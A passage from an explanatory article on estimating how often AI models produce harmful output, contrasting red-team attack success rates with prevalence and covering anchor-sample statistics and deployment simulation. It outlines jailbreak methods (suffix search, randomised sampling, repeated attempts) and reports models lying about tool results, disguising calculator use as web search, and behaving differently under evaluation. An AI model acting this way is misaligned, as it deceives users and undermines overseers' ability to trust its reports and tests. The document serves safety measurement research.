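They give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The two estimands must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its own estimand. The second condition can fail because researchers never observe $D$ or $s$ directly and instead use a list of prompts in place of $D$ and a grader in place of $s$. For example, a grader that errs more often on one system than another can make equally safe systems look different.

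### The best of 392 responses against a single response

One of their examples is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to get Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The other, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for generation exploitation, and concluded that the second was more effective.

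But the two rates were measured differently. For generation exploitation, the researchers drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response and counted the request as a success if that response was harmful. For GCG, they refined the added string over 500 steps and then drew a single response.

Repetition alone can produce a large gap. If one response has probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability that at least one of $K$ responses is harmful is

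$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 0.98.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses per request at each setting. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance per attempt to a small one, and a small chance per attempt gives a much larger chance of at least one success in 49.

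They also tested 160 plain requests from a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreak methods. They drew 50 responses to each request from Llama 2 7B Chat, with highly random sampling and no jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one response each. Their best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of some jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

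These models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model that gives varying answers. Two systems could both score 0.98 on a best-of-392 test with 100 requests and still differ greatly in prevalence. Suppose the first has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always complies with 98 of the requests and never with the other two. A user who asks once gets a harmful answer 1% of the time from the first system and 98% of the time from the second.

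### Harmful prompts that were not harmful

Another problem with the 160 requests was that many were innocuous, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they read them. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had written ten requests for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies, and in some categories the models complied with 80% to 94% of them at the first attempt.

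They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as write campaign materials for particular groups, without asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy, but that rate may largely reflect answers the policy allowed.

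Comparisons between categories are especially unreliable because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. As Chouldechova and colleagues put it, a system may be given a beginner's test in adult content and a graduate-level one in hate speech. A higher success rate in one category could then mean only that its requests were easier.

### From comparison to prevalence

Prevalence, like attack success rate, is an estimand with its own prompts, conditions, success criteria and rule for counting attempts. The two differ in nearly all of these, so anyone who reads an attack success rate as a sign of prevalence is comparing different estimands, usually without saying so.

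| | Typical attack success rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Harmful requests that testers or researchers chose | Everything users type, as often as they type it |
| Conditions | Attackers who adapt until something works | Users as they are, including the few who attack |
| Attempts | Often one success in many is enough | Every response counts once |
| What counts | Compliance with the harmful request | A response in the harmful output class, whatever the user asked |

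A small calculation shows how far apart they can be. Let $h$ be the share of ordinary prompts that request a certain kind of harmful output, $a$ the chance that the model complies with such a request, and $b$ the chance that it produces the same kind of output in reply to any other prompt. Then

$$\text{prevalence} = h\,a + (1-h)\,b$$

Suppose a model produces a harmful output in response to a fraction $a$ = 20% of the prompts that request it and a fraction $b$ = 3 in 100,000 of all other prompts. If 5 in every 100,000 prompts request the output, prevalence is about 4 per 100,000 responses. If 500 do, prevalence is about 103 per 100,000. A red team that measured $a$ perfectly would report 20% in both cases. It would also learn nothing about $b$, which could account for most of the prevalence of harms that users don't ask for, such as biased advice. In practice, a campaign rarely measures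 even $a$, because its testers word their requests to succeed and ordinary users often don't.

### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers worked through a version of this problem decades ago. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish two kinds of testing. In debug testing, testers choose inputs that they expect to make the program fail, so that programmers can fix it. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random with the frequencies expected in real use, which they call the operational profile. If $Q(t)$ is the probability of input $t$ under that profile, and $\phi(t)$ is 1 when the program fails on $t$ and 0 otherwise, the failure probability in use is

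$$\theta = \sum_t Q(t)\,\phi(t)$$

Their programs always give the same output for the same input. For a language model, $\phi(t)$ becomes the prompt-level probability (the chance that one sampled response to prompt $t$ is harmful), and $\theta$ becomes the prevalence.

A failure region, in their terms, is a set of inputs whose failures a single fix would remove, much like a failure mode. Each region has a failure rate, the chance that an input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate, the chance that a test input does. Unless testers sample inputs from the operational profile, the chance of hitting a failure region "bears no necessary relation" to the chance of failure in use.

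The sceptics' best argument against detection modelling is that prevalence is not identifiable from red-team findings alone, because the probability that a campaign produces a particular list of findings depends only on the detection rates. If every failure mode became ten times as common in ordinary use, while the testers and the model's answers to them stayed the same, the expected findings would not change. Adding more teams would improve estimates of how many failure modes there are and how easily testers find them, but not of how often users encounter them.

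A red team's success rate is not necessarily an upper limit on prevalence, even though testers are trying to cause failures and most users aren't. It would be one if testers were at least as likely as users to trigger each kind of failure, but Frankl and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and give a worked example of what can happen without it.

In the example, a program has 20 failure regions. One causes 100 failures per 100,000 runs and the other 19 cause 10 each, so the program fails 290 times per 100,000 runs. Debug testers divide their tests equally among 20 areas, each containing one region. Each test has a 5% chance of finding the largest region when run in its area, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the region in any other area. After 10,000 tests, the testers have almost certainly found and fixed the largest region, and have about a 9% chance of having found any of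 the rest. They would probably see no more failures, but the program would still fail 190 times per 100,000 runs. Running 10,000 operational tests instead, and fixing the failures found, would reduce the expected rate to about 70 per 100,000.

Debug testing does have an early advantage. After 400 tests, it leaves an expected 226 failures per 100,000 runs, compared with 250 for operational testing, because it finds the worst problem sooner. A red team can therefore be a good way to make a model safer even if its results are a poor measure of the model's safety.

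The opposite mistake is also possible. In what Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and fixing failures that hardly ever occur in use, so reliability barely improves. A red team that collected elaborate jailbreaks nobody else would type could have the same problem.

They also doubt that a program has a definite number of faults, since one team may fix with a single change what another team counts as two bugs. This is a problem for capture-recapture, which estimates that number. It matters less for prevalence, because combining two failure modes into one adds their frequencies and leaves the total unchanged.

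### What a finding can prove

Red-team findings can show that a failure is possible even if they don't measure how often it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it isn't meant to measure anything. One harmful response is enough to refute a claim that the model never produces such output. Strictly, it shows only that the prompt-level probability is above zero for one prompt. Prevalence is above zero only if users sometimes type that prompt or another that can produce a harmful response.

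This view predates the recent work on measurement. In 2024 Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and concluded that red-teaming was more qualitative and exploratory than many people outside the field might realise. Each exercise had covered only a limited set of weaknesses, and its findings depended partly on who was on the team. They also cited Wood and Duggan's earlier warning against treating red-teaming as an audit. But they didn't dismiss the practice, which in all six exercises had uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

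### Red-teamers and ordinary users on the same applications

Few organisations have run both red-teaming and field tests on the same systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), an overview of the programme, argues that red-teaming "cannot provide direct insights" into whether failures occur in regular use. In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) therefore asked red-teamers to find out how many violations they could produce, and field testers to find out how often people came across helpful or harmful information in regular use.

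According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application did one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning a trip. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. A plot spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information. NIST told red-teamers to break the applications' guardrails, but asked field testers to get the information they needed. An application violated a guardrail if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content.

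NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier. The scores for guardrail violations, based on annotators' reading of the conversations, were as follows.

| Application and task | Red-team score | Field score | Red-team score divided by field score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 3.87 | 3.42 | 1.13 |
| B, television series | 5.40 | 3.26 | 1.66 |
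| C, meal planning | 4.24 | 2.50 | 1.70 |

As expected, red-teamers produced higher scores than field testers on all three applications. The ratio of red-team to field scores was only slightly above 1 for the trip planner and about 1.7 for the other two, so a developer could not convert red-team results into field results by dividing by a constant. On the overall score, which combined this item with others such as the testers' own impressions, application B did worse in field testing (4.29) than in red-teaming (3.55), so the red-team result was not an upper limit either.

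This is weak evidence. The figures are risk scores from a small pilot, not rates of violation, so a score of 5.40 doesn't mean that 54% of conversations broke a guardrail. Annotators labelled only 508 conversations across all the applications and kinds of test. NIST warns against comparing scores between applications, because each did a different task. The differences between the ratios could come from the application, the task or chance. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scoring method doesn't yet capture measurement uncertainty, so it is better for describing systems than for comparing them. The field testers' conversations weren't a random sample of real use, because NIST chose the tasks.

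The pilot also shows how much scores can depend on the success criteria. For application B, annotators' judgements of field conversations gave the score of 3.26 for violations, but field testers' answers about whether they had seen spoilers gave a score of 0. The testers may have missed spoilers for series they hadn't watched.

### Designs that escape the objection

The objection is decisive against reading prevalence from a list of findings or an attack success rate. It is much weaker against a campaign that records how each prompt relates to ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves accept that comparing success rates for two kinds of harm is reasonable if the requests follow the distribution of harmful prompts in real conversations. Such a test, with one response per request, would measure $a$ in the formula above. A developer could get $h$ by counting how often users make such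 requests, but would still need to examine replies to other prompts to estimate $b$.

Red-teamers could also keep choosing their own attacks if someone estimated how often each prompt occurs in use. If they chose prompts at random with known probabilities, an analyst could reweight the results to match ordinary use. Testers who improvise can't state those probabilities. But the prevalence formula that extends Huggins and Alho's method takes each failure mode's frequency from the developer's logs, not from how easily testers found it, so the argument from software testing doesn't rule it out.

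The formula still has a serious weakness with failures that testers rarely find. In the 20-region example, each of the 19 smaller regions has about a 0.5% chance of turning up in 10,000 tests. Together these regions cause nearly two-thirds of the original failures, but an analyst would usually have none of them to look up in the logs.

Prevalence is harder to estimate from past campaigns. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because earlier researchers' data was not detailed enough to reanalyse, and they warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards. A developer whose archive contains only successful attacks could search its logs for them, but it would learn only the combined frequency of known failures and would have no sound way to add the frequency of unknown ones.

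## The case for adding a random sample

A developer that searches its logs for known failures learns how often those failures occur, but not how many harmful conversations the search missed. The developer can estimate that number from a random sample of the same logs. If people read a random 5% of all conversations, that sample should contain about 5% of the harmful conversations that the search missed. Multiplying the number of missed conversations they find by 20 gives an estimate of the total missed.

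Epidemiologists call this the anchor-stream design, where a stream is any source of case reports. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it for places that have a full list of their members, such as schools, workplaces and retirement communities. A developer's log is likewise a full list of conversations.

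### How the anchor-stream design works

Suppose a retirement community holds a voluntary testing session. Residents who feel ill are more likely to come, so the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of prevalence, although the session may find most of the cases. Afterwards, staff draw a random sample from the list of all residents, test anyone in it who hasn't just been tested, and match the two sets of results by name.

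Let $K$ be the number of cases that the voluntary session found, $R$ the number that only the random sample found, and $\psi$ the sampling fraction. The estimated total is

$$\hat{T} = K + \frac{R}{\psi}$$

The cases in $K$ are already confirmed, so they need no statistical adjustment. Each of the $M$ cases the session missed had a chance $\psi$ of being in the sample, so $R$ should be about $\psi M$, and $R/\psi$ estimates $M$.

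Capture-recapture with two red teams has to assume that their lists are independent. A random sample is independent by design because every resident has the same chance of selection, whether sick or healthy, tested or not. A constant chance can't be correlated with anything, so the covariance that biased the pooled estimate for the two red teams is zero, however unrepresentative the voluntary session is.

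Lyles and colleagues attach four conditions:

- Staff tell people about their selection only after voluntary testing closes, so that it can't influence who comes.
- Staff record the results of both searches and link them to individuals.
- Almost everyone in the sample agrees to a test.
- The tests are accurate.

Logs satisfy the first two conditions easily. Sampling a conversation doesn't change it, and each conversation can carry an identifier, so nobody has to decide whether two findings are the same failure mode. The third condition is harder to meet if privacy rules or contracts prevent the developer from reading some conversations, because those may differ from the rest. Whether the fourth is met depends on the graders.

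The developer also has to record the two searches separately. *Overcoming Repeated Testing Schedule Bias in Estimates of Disease Prevalence* (Schnell, Wascher and Rempala, 2023) considers a programme that tests a random sample of people plus the contacts of known cases. The share of positives among all its tests overestimates prevalence, but the share among the random tests alone is unbiased.

### A worked example

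A developer has logs of 1,000,000 conversations. Reviewers search them for failures that red-teamers have described, and confirm 120 harmful conversations. The developer then draws 50,000 conversations (5%) at random. Readers find 16 harmful ones, of which 6 were already among the 120 and 10 are new. The estimate is

$$120 + \frac{10}{0.05} = 320$$

or 32 per 100,000 conversations. (Counting conversations instead of responses keeps the example simple.) The targeted search therefore found an estimated 120/320, or 37.5%, of the harmful conversations.

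The sample alone gives the same answer, 16/0.05 = 320, so it may seem that the targeted search added nothing. Its contribution is precision. When harmful conversations are rare, the formulas that Lyles and colleagues use give these approximate standard errors:

$$\text{with the targeted search: } \frac{\sqrt{10 \times 0.95}}{0.05} \approx 62 \qquad \text{sample alone: } \frac{\sqrt{16 \times 0.95}}{0.05} \approx 78$$

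To reach a standard error of 62 without the targeted search, the developer would have to read about 78,000 random conversations instead of 50,000.

The combined estimate is more precise because it uses the known count of 120 confirmed cases, so it doesn't depend on how many of them happen to fall in the sample. The table shows the estimates as that number varies and the number of new finds stays at 10. The last column uses the two-list capture-recapture formula, which is also valid because the sample is random.

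| Known cases that fall in the sample | Known cases plus scaled-up new finds | Sample alone | Two-list formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 280 | 420 |
| 6 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 8 | 320 | 360 | 270 |

The two-list formula has the largest standard error, about 101. In effect, it uses the overlap between the lists to estimate the sampling fraction, which the developer already knows.

For rare harms, adding the targeted search multiplies the standard error by roughly the square root of the share of cases that the search missed. Here the search missed 62.5% of cases, so the factor is √0.625, or about 0.79. Halving the standard error would require a search that finds three-quarters of all cases. A search that finds few cases barely reduces the standard error, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

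The sample can also catch common failures that testers rarely find. A failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about five times in the sample of 50,000, even if no red-teamer had thought of it.

### The design on a cancer registry

Reviewers searching logs may list the harmful conversations and keep no record of the harmless ones they opened. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to searches that record only positives and applies it to 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area. Hospital reports supplied 64 confirmed recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences, 19 of which were not among the 64.

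The simple formula gives 64 + 19/(200/1,029), or about 162. The researchers' refined version gives 161.5 with a standard error of 19.1, while the sample alone gives 159.5 with a standard error of 23.7. The gain in precision is modest, as expected when the hospitals had reported only about 40% of the recurrences. No complete count exists to check these estimates, but in simulations where the researchers knew the true number, both methods were right on average and the combined one was more precise.

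A developer could use two of the extensions that Doerfler and colleagues describe. The first is to merge the results of several targeted searches into one list, counting a conversation as known if any search found it. The second is to divide conversations into groups, for example by language, sample some groups more heavily than others, then estimate each group's total separately and add up the totals.

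The registry also shows how hard it is to meet the condition about accurate tests. The 200 sampled patients included 15 whose recurrences had been reported by hospitals and confirmed by reviewers. The sample's reviewers followed the same protocol but decided that 3 of the 15 weren't recurrences. The estimate leaves those 3 out, but nobody rechecked the 52 confirmed cases outside the sample.

### Grading errors when harm is rare

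Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, extend the design to cases where either search, or both, uses an imperfect test. For the random sample alone, they use a standard correction:

$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{share testing positive} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

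Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The correction works well for a disease that affects a tenth of the population, but it is fragile for harms that occur a few dozen times per 100,000.

Suppose a developer uses an automated grader with a specificity of 99.9% on the 50,000 sampled conversations, so it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would produce about 50 false alarms alongside the 16 real cases. A developer who counted the false alarms as new finds would get 120 + 60/0.05 = 1,320, more than four times the correct estimate. Subtracting the expected false alarms would fix this only if the developer knew the specificity almost exactly. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity would shift the result by about 500, which is more than the correct estimate.

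The practical solution is to have people check every flag, which takes little work with only about 66 flags. This doesn't catch harmful conversations that the grader wrongly cleared. If the targeted reviewers would have cleared them too, those conversations are missing from both counts and the estimate is too low.

### Why a large biased search is no substitute

COVID-19 testing suggests that even a large amount of red-teaming would not make the random sample unnecessary. Dempsey (2020), in *Addressing Selection Bias and Measurement Error in COVID-19 Case Count Data*, calculated that the millions of tests in the United States gave estimates of prevalence no more accurate than those from a small random sample, because people with symptoms or a known exposure were more likely to get tested.

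In Indiana, 19,649 people were tested between 25 and 29 April 2020. If infected people were 1.5 times as likely as others to get tested, those tests were about as informative as a random sample of 168 people, after allowing for test errors. With that difference and a true infection rate of 1.8%, about 2.7% of results would be positive even if the tests were perfect, and more testing would not bring that share closer to the true rate.

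Dempsey builds on a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which splits the error in a sample's average into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is how much the measured quantity varies from person to person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and being infected. In a random sample, $\rho$ is zero on average. It usually isn't zero when people choose whether to come, and even a small correlation causes a large error if the sample is a tiny fraction of the population. Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to produce harm, so the correlation between a prompt being chosen and producing harm would probably be much stronger.

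The bias in Indiana's testing was far larger than in the hypothetical case. Corrected for test errors, the state's ordinary testing implied that 11.0% of residents were infected, while a statewide random survey in the same week estimated 1.81%. This implies that infected people were about six times as likely to get tested.

Dempsey then tried to remove the bias with covariates. The method gives more weight to tested people whose characteristics, such as age and fever, made them unlikely to get tested. Huggins and Alho do much the same for capture-recapture. The method needs information about people who didn't get tested, which a random sample supplies.

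| Estimate of active infections in Indiana, late April 2020 | Share of residents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary testing, no weights | 11.0% |
| Weighted by age, sex, race, fever, infection in the household and earlier positive tests | 6.2% |
| Weighted by demographics and fever, using a survey of Facebook users | 4.9% |
| Statewide random survey | 1.81% |

Adjusting for covariates removed between half and two-thirds of the error, but the better of the two weighted estimates was still 2.7 times the survey's figure. Better records might have reduced the error further, since Indiana hadn't published test-takers' symptoms and Dempsey had to take them from a separate, non-random group of 898 people. The survey was also an imperfect benchmark, because only 24% of the people it contacted took part.

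Adjusting for covariates alone may therefore not be enough to correct red-team results. Fever and household exposure are obvious reasons to seek a test, yet most of the estimated infections were still spurious after adjusting for them. Without the random survey, nobody could have known how much bias remained.

### Learning the bias from a survey

An analyst can measure the bias instead of trying to explain it with covariates. Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) did this for England in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*. England had both large-scale targeted testing and a repeated random survey called REACT. The survey gave good estimates for the country's nine regions but imprecise ones for individual local authorities, where it might test only a few hundred people. Targeted testing covered thousands of people in each authority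 but overstated prevalence.

The researchers summarised the bias in one number:

$$\delta = \log\frac{\text{odds of being tested if infected}}{\text{odds of being tested if not infected}}$$

If $\delta$ is 3, an infected person's odds of getting tested are about 20 times those of an uninfected person. The researchers estimated $\delta$ for each region by comparing that region's targeted tests with its survey results, and let it change smoothly from week to week. They then applied each region's $\delta$ to the targeted tests in its local authorities.

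The corrected local figures were more precise than the survey's own. Across five rounds of the survey, they differed from its local results by an average of no more than 0.08 percentage points. They agreed partly because the same rounds had supplied the regional estimates of $\delta$. In a harder test, the researchers estimated $\delta$ without the January 2021 round. The average difference was still only 0.05 points, although the estimates became less precise. But the researchers had survey rounds from before and after the gap, so this test shows that $\delta$ could be estimated between surveys and is weaker evidence that it could be predicted for the future.

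A developer could similarly use a random sample to measure the bias of its targeted log reviews for each category of harm. It could then correct the reviews' estimates for individual languages or weeks in which the random sample is too small to be useful alone.

### Prompts that red-teamers invent

All these methods require both searches to cover the same population. Everyone who took a targeted test in an English region lived there, so they could have been in the survey. Similarly, a conversation that a reviewer finds in the logs could have been in the random sample. A prompt that a red-teamer invents isn't in the logs, so the random sample could not have included it. It can't be part of the overlap between the two searches, and adding it to $K$ would count harm that no user encountered.

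Examples that red-teamers invent can still guide the search. In the worked example, reviewers used descriptions of known failures to find real conversations, and the formula uses those conversations rather than the invented examples.

Without such a search, the random sample can only calibrate a ratio between prevalence and red-team findings. For category $c$,

$$r_c = \frac{\text{prevalence}_c}{F_c}$$

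where $F_c$ is the number of findings. After the next campaign, the developer would multiply the new count by $r_c$ to get a prevalence estimate without drawing a new sample.

Each category needs its own ratio of prevalence to findings. In the earlier invented example, category A had 80 findings and a prevalence of 10 per 100,000 responses, or 0.125 per finding. Category B had 76 findings and a prevalence of 0.4 per 100,000, or about 0.005 per finding. A single ratio for both would give an estimate of a little over 5 per 100,000 for each category, about half the true figure for A and 13 times the true figure for B.

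A random sample large enough to calibrate the ratio is already large enough to measure prevalence directly. The ratio is therefore useful only where there is no adequate sample, such as for a later campaign or a smaller group of users. In category B, a random sample of 50,000 responses would contain 0.2 harmful ones on average, so it would usually contain none and couldn't be used to calibrate the ratio.

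For a later campaign, the ratio must also stay stable. Prevalence is the number of failure modes times their average frequency in use, $N_c\,\bar{q}_c$, and the expected number of findings is $N_c\,p_c$. The number of failure modes cancels, leaving approximately

$$r_c \approx \frac{\bar{q}_c}{p_c}$$

The ratio thus stays valid if the number of failure modes changes, but not if users trigger them more or less often or testers find them more or less easily, unless those two rates change in proportion. If better tools doubled the detection probability in category B, the prevalence estimated from the old ratio would double even though neither the model nor its users had changed. If many more users began asking for one kind of harmful output, prevalence would rise while the findings stayed the same.

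Developers fix the failures that red-teamers find, so the failures that remain are probably harder to find. The next campaign could then produce fewer findings for each harmful response that users see, in which case using the old ratio would make the model look safer than it is.

COVID-19 testing offers some evidence of how far such a ratio can drift. For one demographic group in Indiana, Dempsey estimated that people with a fever were 50 times as likely as others to get tested in early April 2020, but only ten times as likely by the end of the year. Nicholson and colleagues could track gradual changes like this because the survey kept running. A new model or a new red team can change the ratio suddenly. Only repeated measurements on successive real models could show whether it is stable enough to use.

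## The case for measuring real conversations instead

A developer that can grade a large random sample of its own logs doesn't need red-team findings to estimate prevalence. On this view, red-teamers should look for new failures, and nobody should try to turn their findings into rates.

This works less well for rarer harms. In the invented example, a random sample of 700,000 responses would contain about 70 harmful ones in category A, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a quarter. It would contain only about three in category B, too few for that precision.

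Measuring real use also avoids the problem that models may behave differently in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and naming the wrong purpose changed them in the opposite direction. The gap between test and real behavior was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so a single correction factor wouldn't fix it.

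Until people are using a model, however, developers have no logs to measure how often it produces harmful outputs, and they would like to know before release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to avoid this problem with a method they call deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. For each one, they give the new model the conversation up to and including that message and have it write the next response. A grader then judges only that response.

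If $X$ is the new model and $Y$ the old one, the forecast for category $c$ is

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \text{share of harmful responses when } X \text{ answers messages written to } Y$$

After release, the same grader judges a sample of real conversations with $X$, which gives the actual rate, $r_c(X)$. The forecast can be wrong because users write different things to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product.

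The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly kinds of deception or poor conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but froze those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

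The team registered a first set of frozen forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, both of which had favoured their own method.

### How close the forecasts came

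OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds, because some categories are always far more common than others. A harder test is whether the simulation does better than assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it didn't do so overall. The researchers scored each forecast $p$ by

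$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of harmful responses among the $N$ they sampled. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Common categories have the most influence on this average. The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, where it forecast 198 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. But compared with reusing the previous rate, it lost about as much accuracy on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. It forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000, while the previous rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. Its largest proportional error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search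 the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed. Its forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation for those and the old rate for the rest.

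To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. Because the messages and model were unchanged, any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate must come mainly from the replay. This was the source of most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will write. The test doesn't show that old conversations would remain a good guide after a big change in what a model can do.

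Simulation can also reveal failures that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit of the simulated conversations would have found it before release. This is only one case, identified in retrospect, and the failure was fairly common.

### Predicting use from prompts chosen to cause trouble

Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with an OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts. The test uses real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and measures the share that produce an unsafe response. They tried to convert these scores into rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use, one category at a time. This appears to be the closest published test of whether correcting adversarial results by category can give prevalence.

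The first, easier question was whether the score and the rate in actual use moved in the same direction from one model to the next. Nine categories and three new releases gave 27 comparisons. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 16 of them and simulation in 20. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts was correct in 7 and simulation in 12.

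Three of the six misses were in one category, extremism. Every model scored 0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the comparison is 7 of 10 against 9 of 10, a difference of only two cases. The ties still reflect a real weakness, because the test missed a rise in the rate of extremist content in use from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

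To predict actual rates, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales for each category:

$$\log q_c = \alpha_c \log x_c + \beta_c$$

Here $x_c$ is the Challenging Prompts score, $q_c$ is the rate in use, and $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ are constants estimated from earlier models. If $\alpha_c$ is 1, the rate in use is a fixed multiple of the score, which is the same as assuming a constant ratio between prevalence and red-team findings. The fit is therefore a more flexible version of the calibration that an anchor sample would allow.

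Each line was fitted to only three points, one each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and estimating its two constants uses up most of the information in them. The table compares the predictions for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses, with the simulation's forecasts and with GPT-5.2's rates.

| Category | Predicted from Challenging Prompts | Predicted by simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
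|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Other sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
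| Hate | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |

In seven of the nine categories, the prediction from Challenging Prompts was within a factor of about two of the actual rate. It missed by much more in the other two, where GPT-5.4 scored 0%. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the score had fallen from 7.7% to zero and the line predicted a similar drop in the rate during real use, but the actual rate barely changed.

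Even the reasonable predictions are weak evidence that the test is useful, because the line was fitted to three measurements of real use. If the scores carried no information, the fit would still tend to predict a rate near the average of past rates. The median error was a factor of about 1.9 for the Challenging Prompts predictions, 1.5 for simulation and 1.4 for assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2. The Challenging Prompts prediction was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in four of the nine categories, but only slightly.

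In two categories, the fitted line slopes the wrong way. Recalculating from the published rates gives an $\alpha_c$ of about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content, which means that models with worse scores had lower rates of harmful output in real use. When GPT-5.4's score for sexual content rose from 3.9% to 6.7%, the line therefore predicted that its rate in real use would fall to 53.9 per 100,000. The actual rate rose to 110.2, moving in the same direction as the raw score.

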